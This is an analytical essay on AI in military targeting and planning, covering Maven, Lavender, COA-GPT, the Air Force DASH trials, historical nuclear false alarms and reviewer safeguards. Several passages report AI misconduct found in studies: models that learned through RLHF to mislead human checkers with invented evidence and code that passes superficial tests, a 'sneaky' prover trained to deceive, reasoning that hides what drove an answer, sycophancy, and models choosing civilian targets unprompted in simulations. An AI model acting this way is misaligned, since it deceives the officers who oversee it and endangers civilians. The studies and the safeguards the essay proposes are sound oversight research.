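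A single error can't show whether such systems make civilian deaths more or less common. In November 2026 The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, published Namir Shabibi's attempt to find out, which used Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia. According to Manson's book, Maven's AI arrived at an airbase there in December 2017, so Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures from which the rates per strike and the changes below are calculated.

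| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | × 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | × 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | × 1.3 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least × 1.4 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19. The rise from one in seven strikes to one in five is also uncertain, because the numbers are small: about nine of 64 strikes and about 31 of 153. Chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in four.

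The comparison can't show that Maven caused either change. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military also relied more on contractors. In The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*, a drone pilot and strike analyst who served there said there was "almost no quality control" on the vetting of strikes. Any of these changes could have raised the number of deaths without AI.

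No one outside the military knows which strikes used Maven, and some of the 153 may have involved no AI at all. Shabibi acknowledges this and says it is close to impossible to establish AI's role in a large enough sample while the Pentagon so rarely discloses it. His narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, is sound. The data also contain no good evidence that it increased harm per strike. They are consistent with the worry about volume, because one of Maven's aims was to find more targets faster, but the looser rules would have had the same effect.

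Counts of civilian deaths also depend on which records are used. In an earlier set of Airwars data, The Intercept (2020) counted between 71 and 139 civilians killed in 31 incidents that the military had confirmed or that at least two credible sources supported, compared with the military's own total of two.

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is "critical" to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war. The article carries no reply from the Pentagon. A proper test of Palantir's claim would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules, and only the Pentagon has the records to do this. The Pentagon has linked Maven to particular strikes at least once, in 2024, when a Central Command official said the software had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty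 there, whom Airwars identified as a 20-year-old student.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's military has used a system called Gospel to propose buildings and other structures to attack in Gaza, and another called Lavender that deals with people. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, told the newspaper Ynet that staff used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system produced 100 in a day.

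Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an article that the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine in April 2024. Six anonymous intelligence officers told him that Lavender scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people, though the number depended on where the army set the threshold. After staff checked a sample and found the system right about 90% of the time, the army let them rely on its lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the person was a man.

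The Israeli military disputes this. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine every target independently. That requirement doesn't strictly contradict the officers' accounts, since staff may skip a required check when many targets are waiting. But the two sides do contradict each other on what Lavender produces. The accounts of six people who worked with the system are substantial evidence, though outsiders can't verify them. A log of when each reviewer opened and approved a file would show how long approvals took, but the public has seen none.

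If the officers' figures are right, one person could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. An error rate of 10% would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. Confirming that a target is male catches an error only when the person marked is a woman, so it would have missed nearly all of the 3,700. What a reviewer checks matters at least as much as how long he takes. A reviewer who spends twenty seconds comparing the name on a phone account with the suspect's name might catch a mistaken identity that he would miss in ten minutes with a summary.

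Shereshevsky's experiments with Israeli personnel, which found no automation bias, did not recreate this kind of pressure to get through a long list.

### Whether approval becomes a formality

Supporters argue that such software gives people back time to think. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Maven can also show the positions of civilians and friendly forces on the same map as the target, where a reviewer is more likely to notice them. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that Palantir now stresses civilian protection.

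Human staffs also made terrible mistakes without modern AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 2015 air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The embassy case resembles Minab, because American databases still had the embassy at its old address. A system that compared those databases with a current map might have prevented the bombing. There is also evidence that operators don't trust Maven blindly. During its development, soldiers switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy had dropped.

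Critics accept that a person gives the final approval but doubt that this is much of a safeguard. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). An approving officer who sees only finished files that look much alike may have no practical way to find a bad one.

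The disagreement is largely about whether a headquarters uses the time it saves to scrutinize each target more closely or to strike more targets. An anonymous official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models added another fivefold gain. If those gains multiply and a headquarters uses all of them to strike more, the same reviewers will have a fiftieth of the time for each target. Total harm can also rise while accuracy improves. If software halves the share of mistaken strikes and the number of strikes grows tenfold, there will be five times as many mistaken strikes. Hitting more targets early may shorten some wars and save lives overall, as a supporter could argue, but nobody has shown this for Maven. CSIS's evidence covers speed and staffing, not errors.

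Rejection rates would help to settle the matter, but if officers send back only one file in 1,000, either the files are excellent or the officers are not really reading them. A headquarters could find out which by adding files with known faults, such as a clinic labelled as a depot, to the queue during an exercise and counting how many the reviewers stop. This would be easy to arrange because Maven is used in regular exercises.

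Planning involves the same choice. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose similar software for supplying ammunition to artillery, partly because units that fire faster will run out sooner. They also suggest it for planning air sorties, which now begins 72 hours ahead. A shorter cycle would let planners use fresher intelligence, improving safety as well as speed. But if the cycle fell to 24 hours, the people who check the plan would have a third of the time, so the software would have to cut their work by at least two-thirds. An ammunition plan is a better place to start than a strike list, because a commander can usually redirect a lorry heading to the wrong unit.

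### Designs for a long queue

One proposal is to tie review time to the stakes. Ten reviewers working around the clock have 14,400 minutes a day. If they gave 45 minutes to each of the 200 most dangerous targets, they would still have almost seven minutes for each of the other 800. That is a better use of their time than an equal share, but someone has to choose the 200. In Minab, a rule based on the file's label would have put a naval base among the routine targets. The rule needs to use information from outside the file, such as whether a public map shows a school or clinic on the same block.

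A minimum review time is also easy to meet without thinking about the target, because a reviewer can let the clock run while doing something else. A commander can instead limit the number of strikes to what the staff can review. If each target needs 30 minutes, ten people can handle 480 in 24 hours, and the 481st must wait unless the headquarters finds more reviewers. A missile launcher that is about to move may escape during that wait, so the limit needs an exception for urgent threats and a record of how often officers use it.

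Forced cross-checks require a second person or a second source before approval. They help more when the two checks are independent. If two reviewers working from separate evidence each overlook 40% of wrong labels, only 16% will get past both. If both read the same file with the same outdated code, the second may overlook everything the first did, for twice the work. A second signature probably would not have saved the school, but a second source might have, since Semafor found that a fair amount of public information showed a school on the site.

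Software could run that comparison on every target and send people only the conflicts. But public maps contain errors, and an enemy who knew about the check could add false schools to them, so a conflict should lead to a closer look rather than an automatic veto. The experiments in which people had to answer before seeing the machine's advice suggest that reviewers may also reject more of the sound targets.

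Showing gaps in the data counters the false confidence that a complete-looking map creates. The target file might include the note "Function last confirmed 2012. Newer pictures not compared. Two databases not searched." Some Central Command staff believed that Maven checked the age of the underlying intelligence, and a plain statement that it does not would have corrected them.

But every file has gaps, and a reviewer who sees forty unsearched sources on each one will stop reading the list. The list should show only the gaps that bear on the target, which the software can identify only if it has some sign that a relevant record exists. An agency that can't share its notes could share an index of them, so that the file would show "a 2019 note exists on this building" even if the text stayed in the other system. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that access to data was the main obstacle in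 both of their planning cases, more than writing the software, because individual units keep much of the material in slides and spreadsheets. Building an index would take less work than connecting every system, but an officer would still need the authority to hold a target back until someone had read the note.

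## Recommendations written by language models

A target file has fixed fields, so a reviewer can see when one is empty. But if an officer asks a language model (software that writes text in reply to a request) to summarise the file in prose, and the model leaves out a doubt about how a building is used, the summary will still read as if it were complete.

An officer can ask a language model for a summary, an answer to a question or a course of action. A summary requires the model to decide which facts matter. An answer also requires it to interpret what the officer meant. A course of action requires it to make assumptions about the enemy and choose what to do. Even a summary can steer a decision through its wording. For example, a summary that opens with "the enemy is weakest in the north" comes close to recommending an attack there. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying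 "AI"* that such framing effects can undermine the judgement of people who use decision support systems.

### From orders to a plan

Military staffs analyse the mission, develop courses of action, test them in wargames or simulations, and choose one. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes AI tools for these steps, but notes that secrecy leaves few public evaluations of complete systems. One exception is *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), which describes a US Army Research Laboratory prototype in detail, including the text of its instructions. The prototype was built on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since surpassed.

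The instructions describe the model as a commander's assistant and include a few sentences of doctrine and the two allowed commands. The model can order a unit to move to a point and attack anything on the way, or to engage a particular enemy unit. Staff then supply the mission, the terrain and a list of units. In the published test, 16 friendly units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side.

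Within seconds, the model returns a plan with a name, an outline of the strategy and one command for each friendly unit. The outline must cover why the plan is feasible, suited to the mission and worth the resources it requires, and how it differs from the alternatives.

Software then draws the plan as arrows on a map. Staff comment in plain language, and the model revises the plan. To keep the test consistent, the researchers used the same two comments every time. The first was to send both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft. The second was to assign one bridge to the scout unit alone and split the remaining ground units between two enemy artillery positions.

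Once someone approves the plan, the software runs it in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. The plan gains 10 points for each unit that crosses a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and loses 10 for each retreat over a bridge and each friendly unit lost.

The researchers ran five plans ten times each for every version of the system. Even without comments, the text-only version outscored earlier AI methods on average, including one trained on 112,000 simulated battles. Comments raised the scores and made them more consistent. The best version scored 3.4% lower than a human expert on average, but the system lost more friendly units than the other methods, and the expert lost the fewest. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that the system lost more units because the model gave each unit a single command at the start, while the expert and the other methods could react throughout the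 battle. The test therefore compared written plans with live control, so it does not show whether the expert would have written a better plan.

The order of the steps is a weakness, because the commander approves the plan before seeing the simulated casualties. Putting those figures beside the arrows would help only as far as the simulation is realistic. The simulated enemy followed a script and mostly waited at fixed positions near the crossings, so a plan that would collapse under a counter-attack could still score well. The score also leaves out civilians, fuel and rules of engagement. *IFPV* (2026) criticises designs that use language models to validate plans without a detailed simulation and measured results, and its own design combines language models with both. This combination can reveal that a unit will arrive late, but not an enemy move that the designers left out of the simulation.

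### The Air Force's DASH experiments

Since April 2025, the US Air Force has tested planning tools with working operators in Las Vegas, in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each round, which lasts about two weeks, software teams build or adapt tools while battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign them to tasks, test the tools. American and Canadian personnel took part in the first round, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025). British operators joined for the third, and US Space Force members have worked alongside the airmen in 2026.

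| Round | Task | People alone | With AI tools | Quality reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Suggest actions against a target | – | Seven times faster | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to a target | 3 options in 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Error rate similar to people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build full courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 97% workable for the best tool, 48% for people |
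| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | 1 task in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 tasks in the same time | No figure |
| DASH, July 2026 | Plan while the rules of engagement change | – | – | No figure |

Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates a 400-fold gain in speed per plan in DASH 2, but this leaves out the time a person needs to read the plans. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At about 300 solutions per problem, an officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read them. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports that the tools ranked their solutions and often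 gave reasons for the ranking. A hurried officer will read only the top of the list, so the ranking matters more than the 290 or so solutions further down.

Some of the plans would not have worked. One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, although the Air Force thought a single correction would have raised this above 90%. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team running the experiment, gave the example that a tool might recommend an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from the weapon's sensor. To notice this error, a reviewer would need to know how the weapon is guided and what weather is forecast.

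The most striking result came from DASH 3, which involved six companies and an Air Force software team. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force account, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the plans people wrote. The Air Force judged the plans itself and has not published a scoring method or the number of plans. It also compared the best tool with human performance in general, though using the average tool would have been fairer.

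Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, added several cautions in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put the operators under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same 20 or so pages of briefing, but the people forgot some of it. The company with the best tool reformatted every spreadsheet and rewrote the text so its software could use them. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan a unit can carry out.

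Weather is another reason for caution. It had caused the error that Claude described in DASH 2, but the DASH 3 simulation could not fully include it, so staff announced effects such as a closed airfield manually. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning output with no basis in the data, but a plan based only on true facts can still fail because it overlooks one.

DASH 3 is fair evidence that a tool with well-prepared data can outperform overloaded people on problems they have not trained for, but it does not show that the tool would beat an experienced staff at its usual work. The headline figures don't measure how well an officer chooses with the tool's help. The published results also don't cover how many opportunities the human-machine teams missed or how confident operators were, although both questions were in the tender for the experiment, posted on BidNet Direct.

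In MASH, the "multi" version of DASH, tools from different companies passed their results to one another. Henley, in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, quotes a captain who said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and now finished five or six in that time, or about one every ten minutes. This fivefold gain is much smaller than 400-fold, but it is probably closer to what a headquarters would see, because it includes the people's own work. Some of it may also reflect a week's practice. Linking tools also lets errors accumulate, because each tool builds on the errors of the one before. If three tools are each right 90% of the time and err independently, the whole chain is right 73% of the time.

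Operators in MASH also acted as evaluators, with the developers sitting behind them. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, 2026). The organisers changed the rules of engagement during play in the next round, which took place in July 2026 according to a photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. In that article, Henley does not say what share of the round's plans were workable. That figure would be especially useful because a plan that was lawful when the model wrote it may be forbidden a few minutes later.

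### Errors that read well

A language model's mistakes are worded as confidently as the rest of its output, so they are often harder to notice than a sensor fault, such as a track that jumps 50 miles. COA-GPT's instructions include a sample plan for the model to imitate, and that plan contains two errors. The entry for an aviation unit has an attack command with the ten-digit number of an infantry unit, and another entry uses a command that is missing from the list of allowed ones. A person reading the strategy would be unlikely to notice either error, but a short program that checks the numbers and commands would catch both. Software should therefore check whatever has a fixed form before a person reads the plan.

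Omissions are harder to find because there is nothing on the page to check. To measure them, headquarters staff could add ten important details to a set of reports, such as a closed bridge or a doubt about a source, and count how many appear in the summary. If nine do, a commander can decide whether losing one in ten is acceptable for the summary's purpose. The test can also show which kinds of detail tend to be left out.

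A model may also agree too readily with the commander. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that AI assistants often tailored their answers to users' stated views and gave up correct answers when users questioned them. The tests of COA-GPT could not expose this, because the researchers' two comments were both sensible and following them counted as success. Staff can test for such agreement by submitting the same situation twice, once with a note that the commander prefers the northern crossing and once with a note that he prefers the southern. The recommended plan may reasonably change, but if the estimate of enemy strength at each crossing changes too, the model is adjusting the facts to fit his preference.

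Asking for several plans seems a natural safeguard, but they may all depend on the same assumption. Park and colleagues point out that plans rely heavily on a prediction of what the enemy will do, so a mistake in that prediction carries over into the plans built on it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the enemy will not behave as predicted, in which case all three plans fail. Otherwise each has its own 10% chance of failing:

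Chance that one plan fails = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%

Chance that all three fail = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1³ = 20%

A commander who thought the three plans were independent would put the second figure at 0.28³, or about 2%. Giving the plans different names and arrows would encourage that belief. The remedy is to ask for at least one plan that would still work if the main assumption were false.

### Unlawful recommendations

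Workable plans can still be unlawful. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three general-purpose models in 90 simulated air conflicts. In each simulation, one model controlled six unnamed countries for 14 turns and chose three actions per country each turn from a menu of 30. The actions ranged from diplomatic messages to strikes on military sites, dual-use sites such as power stations, and civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps.

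| Model | Civilian sites struck per simulation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | 3.47 | 2.03 to 4.91 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 1.50 | 0.41 to 2.59 |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | 0.90 | 0.11 to 1.69 |

The share of simulations in which a model attacked civilian sites ranged from 16.7% to 66.7% across models. Only the difference between LLaMA and Gemini was statistically reliable. The number of civilian strikes did not differ detectably between conflicts set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

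Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area, based on three past attacks on each kind of target. The average expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall acknowledges that these numbers are too rough to predict casualties, but they suggest that testing only the first request could miss how a model behaves later in a crisis.

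LLaMA's 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation came from 252 choices, a rate of about 1.4%. If the strikes were spread evenly, an officer who reviewed 20 choices would see none about three times in four, and might conclude that the model was safe.

The benchmark is good evidence that a model can choose an unlawful target without anyone asking for one. Drinkall therefore argues that testing whether models refuse openly illegal orders is not enough. The benchmark does not show how often systems in service would choose such targets, because the models were unmodified and newer ones have since replaced them. They also played governments rather than advising an officer, and the menu offered them a hospital as a target.

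In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. The leading commercial models largely kept within the law, but small models designed for computers in the field broke it at rates approaching 70%. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers removed information or compressed a model to fit on weaker hardware. A headquarters that tests the full-sized model therefore can't assume a compressed copy in a vehicle will behave the same way.

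Li and colleagues score separately whether a model names the legal limits that apply and whether its plan respects them. Reviewers should do the same, since a plan can mention a nearby hospital and still include a strike that would destroy it. Plans broke the law less often when models wrote out their reasoning first.

### Training a model to be checked

Developers can also train a model to make its mistakes easier for people to spot. Kirchner and colleagues (2024), then at OpenAI, tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using grade-school mathematics problems with known answers.

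One training method has a strong model, the prover, write solutions and a much smaller model, the verifier, judge them. Researchers first train the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, then train the prover in two roles. The prover earns a high reward for convincing the verifier with a correct solution in its "helpful" role, or with a wrong one in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then train the verifier on the new wrong solutions and repeat the cycle. The verifier gets better at catching deceptive solutions, so the helpful prover has to write solutions that even a weak judge can follow.

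As training went on, people with limited time also became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, but less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. The method therefore also produces a model skilled at misleading people, which its developers must keep out of use. When the researchers instead rewarded only correct answers, the model solved more problems, but people made nearly twice as many errors when checking its work. Training for checkability improved the model's accuracy only about half as much, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax.

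Giving up some accuracy for more readable answers may be worthwhile when a person has to approve each answer. As a hypothetical example, suppose one model is right 95% of the time and reviewers catch 30% of its errors, while a more readable model is right 92% of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors. In 1,000 recommendations, reviewers would miss 35 errors from the first model and 24 from the second. Without review, the first model would be better, with 50 errors compared with 80.

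Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training models to give answers that people rate highly. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge answers to questions about a long text or solutions to programming problems. After the training, they approved more of the answers, although the model was no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The model had learned to choose or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to run.

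The two results differ because Kirchner's helpful prover was rewarded for answers that were both correct and convincing to the judge, while Wen's model was rewarded for approval alone. This matters for military tools whose developers rely on operators' reactions. A supplier that trained a model on which plans officers accepted could end up with plans that are more persuasive but no sounder. Rising trust, which the Air Force reported as a success of DASH 3, would not show whether the plans had become sounder or only more persuasive.

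Kirchner's method is hard to apply to a whole battle plan, because no one has an answer key for it. It suits the parts that have right answers, such as fuel, distances, timings and whether a route crosses a forbidden zone. Developers could train a model to set these out so that a lieutenant can check them in two minutes, and leave the judgement about the enemy to someone with more experience.

Later work has shown that a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, slipped hints into questions and looked at cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Li and colleagues' finding that reasoning reduces legal violations can still hold, since writing out the steps may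 improve an answer without disclosing everything that influenced it. An officer should therefore check the stated reasons and not rely on them to reveal whether the commander's preference decided the recommendation.

### A second model as critic

Another approach is to have a second model look for faults. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to criticise computer code. It found more errors than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported problems that did not exist. People working with the model reported fewer such problems than the model did alone.

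*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) uses language models to write and test military plans. Five models with different roles each propose a plan. Other models play the enemy and attack each plan, and an adjudicating model revises the best two before choosing one. The evaluation uses 50 scenarios, including air defence and the evacuation of civilians, and measures how varied the plans are and how well they perform. Models that play the enemy could expose an assumption shared by the plans that a scripted simulation would miss.

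The design's checks overlap, however. One scores a plan on doctrine, such as whether it has a clear objective and enough supplies. Another is a simple wargame that calculates losses from each side's combat power, adjusted for how well the plan fits doctrine. A plan that only sounds as if it follows doctrine could therefore do well on both. The paper describes the two checks as limited.

A critic may also make the same mistakes as the first model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying the critic from another supplier is therefore sensible but not enough. It helps more to give the critic different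 information, such as the weather forecast or the latest rules of engagement, or to have it run a calculation instead of giving an opinion.

If few plans have serious faults, many of a critic's objections will be false alarms, just as many of a classifier's "hostile" labels are wrong when few contacts are hostile. Staff can cope if they can check each objection in seconds. They can do that with "The weapon needs a clear view, and the 14:00 forecast is for cloud", but not with "the plan may underestimate environmental risk".

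### What a written recommendation should contain

The table shows four parts that make a written recommendation quick to check, with examples from an invented river crossing with air support.

| Part | Example | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Source for each claim | "The bridge can carry tanks: engineers' survey, 3 May, page 4" | Open the page and compare |
| Assumptions | "The enemy's artillery stays east of the river. All three plans depend on this." | Send a drone to look |
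| Rejected options | "Northern bridge: adds 40 minutes" | Reconsider it if the deadline moves |
| Conditions for failure | "Cloud below 2,000 feet at 14:00 hides the target from the weapon" | Assign someone to watch the forecast |

A model can cite a real document for a statement that the document does not contain, so the reviewer should be able to open the exact passage with one click. Software, rather than the model, should list the documents that the model received, so that the list comes from a record instead of the model's own account. The list would also show when an input, such as the weather forecast, had not been supplied.

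The list of assumptions should be short and begin with those that every option shares. A model asked for assumptions can easily list 30, most of them harmless, such as the assumption that radios will work. Staff can ask which assumptions would change the recommendation if they were false, then test the answer by reversing each in turn and requesting a new plan. If the plan stays the same when staff change the assumed position of the enemy's artillery, either the position does not matter or the model has ignored it.

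Showing the rejected options lets a commander see whether the model considered the obvious alternative. But a model can also invent weak alternatives that make its recommendation look better. If the plans were simulated, the software should show the rejected plans' scores and losses from its own records. COA-GPT's results suggest that a commander may prefer a plan that scored slightly lower but lost fewer soldiers.

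A plan needs to state the conditions under which it would fail, with a number, a time and a person responsible for checking them. Nobody can act on "Weather may affect the operation." If the plan gives the cloud height and the hour, the staff officer responsible can check the forecast at 13:30 and tell the commander while there is still time to change the weapon.

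## Strategic decisions by national leaders

A staff officer who doubts a plan for a river crossing can check the bridge survey, but a president deciding whether to send troops usually has a few pages or a short briefing that several layers of staff have condensed from many reports. If each of four layers has an 80% chance of passing on a particular doubt, the doubt reaches the president only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

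Even with a perfect summary of the situation, national leaders may disagree about what to aim for. An air-defence crew agrees that it should stop missiles and spare airliners, but a cabinet may be divided over whether reassuring an ally is worth the risk of war. Predictions are also hard to check, because the adversary reacts to what leaders do. If a machine predicts an invasion, the president sends troops to the border, and no invasion follows, the prediction may have been wrong or the troops may have prevented the attack. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the troops.

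Leaders also see too few crises to learn whose advice to trust. Suppose one adviser, human or machine, is right 90% of the time and another 70%. The weaker adviser still has a 15% chance of being right in at least nine of ten crises. A radar operator may assess ten contacts in an hour, but a president may not face ten comparable crises in eight years. According to CSET, training data about war are also scarce, so traditional intelligence methods can be more useful than a model's prediction, and nobody can fully remove the uncertainty about what an enemy will do.

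Most strategic decisions take days or months, but a warning of nuclear attack may leave a leader only minutes to decide, about as long as Captain Rogers had.

### Two false alarms

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast can arrive much sooner. A government that fears losing its own missiles on the ground may plan to launch them before the enemy's warheads land. Detecting the attack, checking the warning and briefing the leader use up part of that time. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes Robert Gates, a former CIA director, who wrote that an American president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

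Both superpowers built networks of satellites, radars and computers to gain time. Each network produced a serious false alarm.

| | United States, 9 November 1979 | Soviet Union, 26 September 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine displayed | About 1,400 missiles in a realistic mass attack | Five launches, with reliability marked "highest" |
| Where the error arose | In the computer that combined the sensor reports | In a satellite's view of the missile fields |
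| Other evidence | Satellites and radars were working and had detected nothing | A second group of operators had seen no missiles |
| Who doubted it | Officers at several command posts | The duty officer who had to validate the warning |

The figure of 1,400 comes from the National Security Archive. The American error began at NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Its computers combined the sensor reports and sent the result to the other command posts. That morning, data from a simulated attack entered the live system. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979), a White House military aide, forwarded the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. According to Brown, NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. Studying the same screen more closely would not have helped much, because the simulation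 imitated a real attack.

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explain that the satellites and some radars also sent their data straight to the main command posts, which gave officers there a source besides NORAD. The satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor and the radars detect the missile itself, so one natural event is unlikely to fool both. Within 60 seconds, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, had noticed that the sensors did not support NORAD's display. Ten fighters still took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board.

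Brown wrote that officers had settled the matter in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* counts eight minutes before NORAD was confident that no attack was under way. For a president with only three minutes to decide, two minutes is most of the available time.

The investigators were unsure of the cause, though many accounts blame a technician who loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that months of testing had failed to reproduce the exact fault, and left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it. NORAD then built a separate site for testing software, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

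A famous story about the November alarm is probably about a later one. Gates wrote that national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski received a call at 3 a.m. reporting 2,200 incoming missiles, and was a minute from calling the president when a third call cancelled the alarm. But Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m., and Kimball (2019) dates the call to 3 June 1980. The figure of 2,200 is also consistent with the fault that night, when a faulty chip put twos in place of zeros in NORAD's messages, starting at 2:26 a.m. in Washington.

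The June alarm also exposed a flaw in NORAD's test messages. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, so a single wrong digit turned a routine test into an attack warning. NORAD's staff could not see what the other posts were receiving, so when Strategic Air Command called to ask about the missiles on its screen, they did not know what it was talking about. Engineers later gave the test message its own format and installed a display of outgoing messages at NORAD.

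Frequent false indications gave officers practice in doubting the machine. Hart and Goldwater count 147 formal discussions of possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, about one every four days, and none involved an actual attack. That record makes scepticism reasonable, but Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained of complacency. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* also attributes some of the officers' doubt in 1979 to low political tension, though the National Security Archive describes US-Soviet relations as already strained. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these incidents, argued that the same alarm during a crisis, or alongside a Soviet missile test, could have ended worse.

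### Why Petrov doubted the satellites

In 1983 a satellite system that had just entered service gave false warnings of missile launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow, where he had to validate the system's warnings. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalls a siren and a red screen with the word "launch". The system then reported four more launches, and the alert changed to "missile strike". His instructions required him to go by the computer, but he telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction.

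According to RFE/RL, Stanislav Petrov doubted the warning for three reasons: an American attack would surely involve more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The third reason was weaker than it sounds, because the radars would also have detected nothing for about the first 15 minutes of a real attack. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that the radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which gave about 15 minutes' warning, compared with 30 from the satellites.

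The number of missiles was better evidence, but it depended on an assumption about American plans and on luck. Forden points out that sunlight could have made the system report hundreds of launches, which would have removed Petrov's main reason for doubt. The 1979 display showed more than enough missiles to pass his test.

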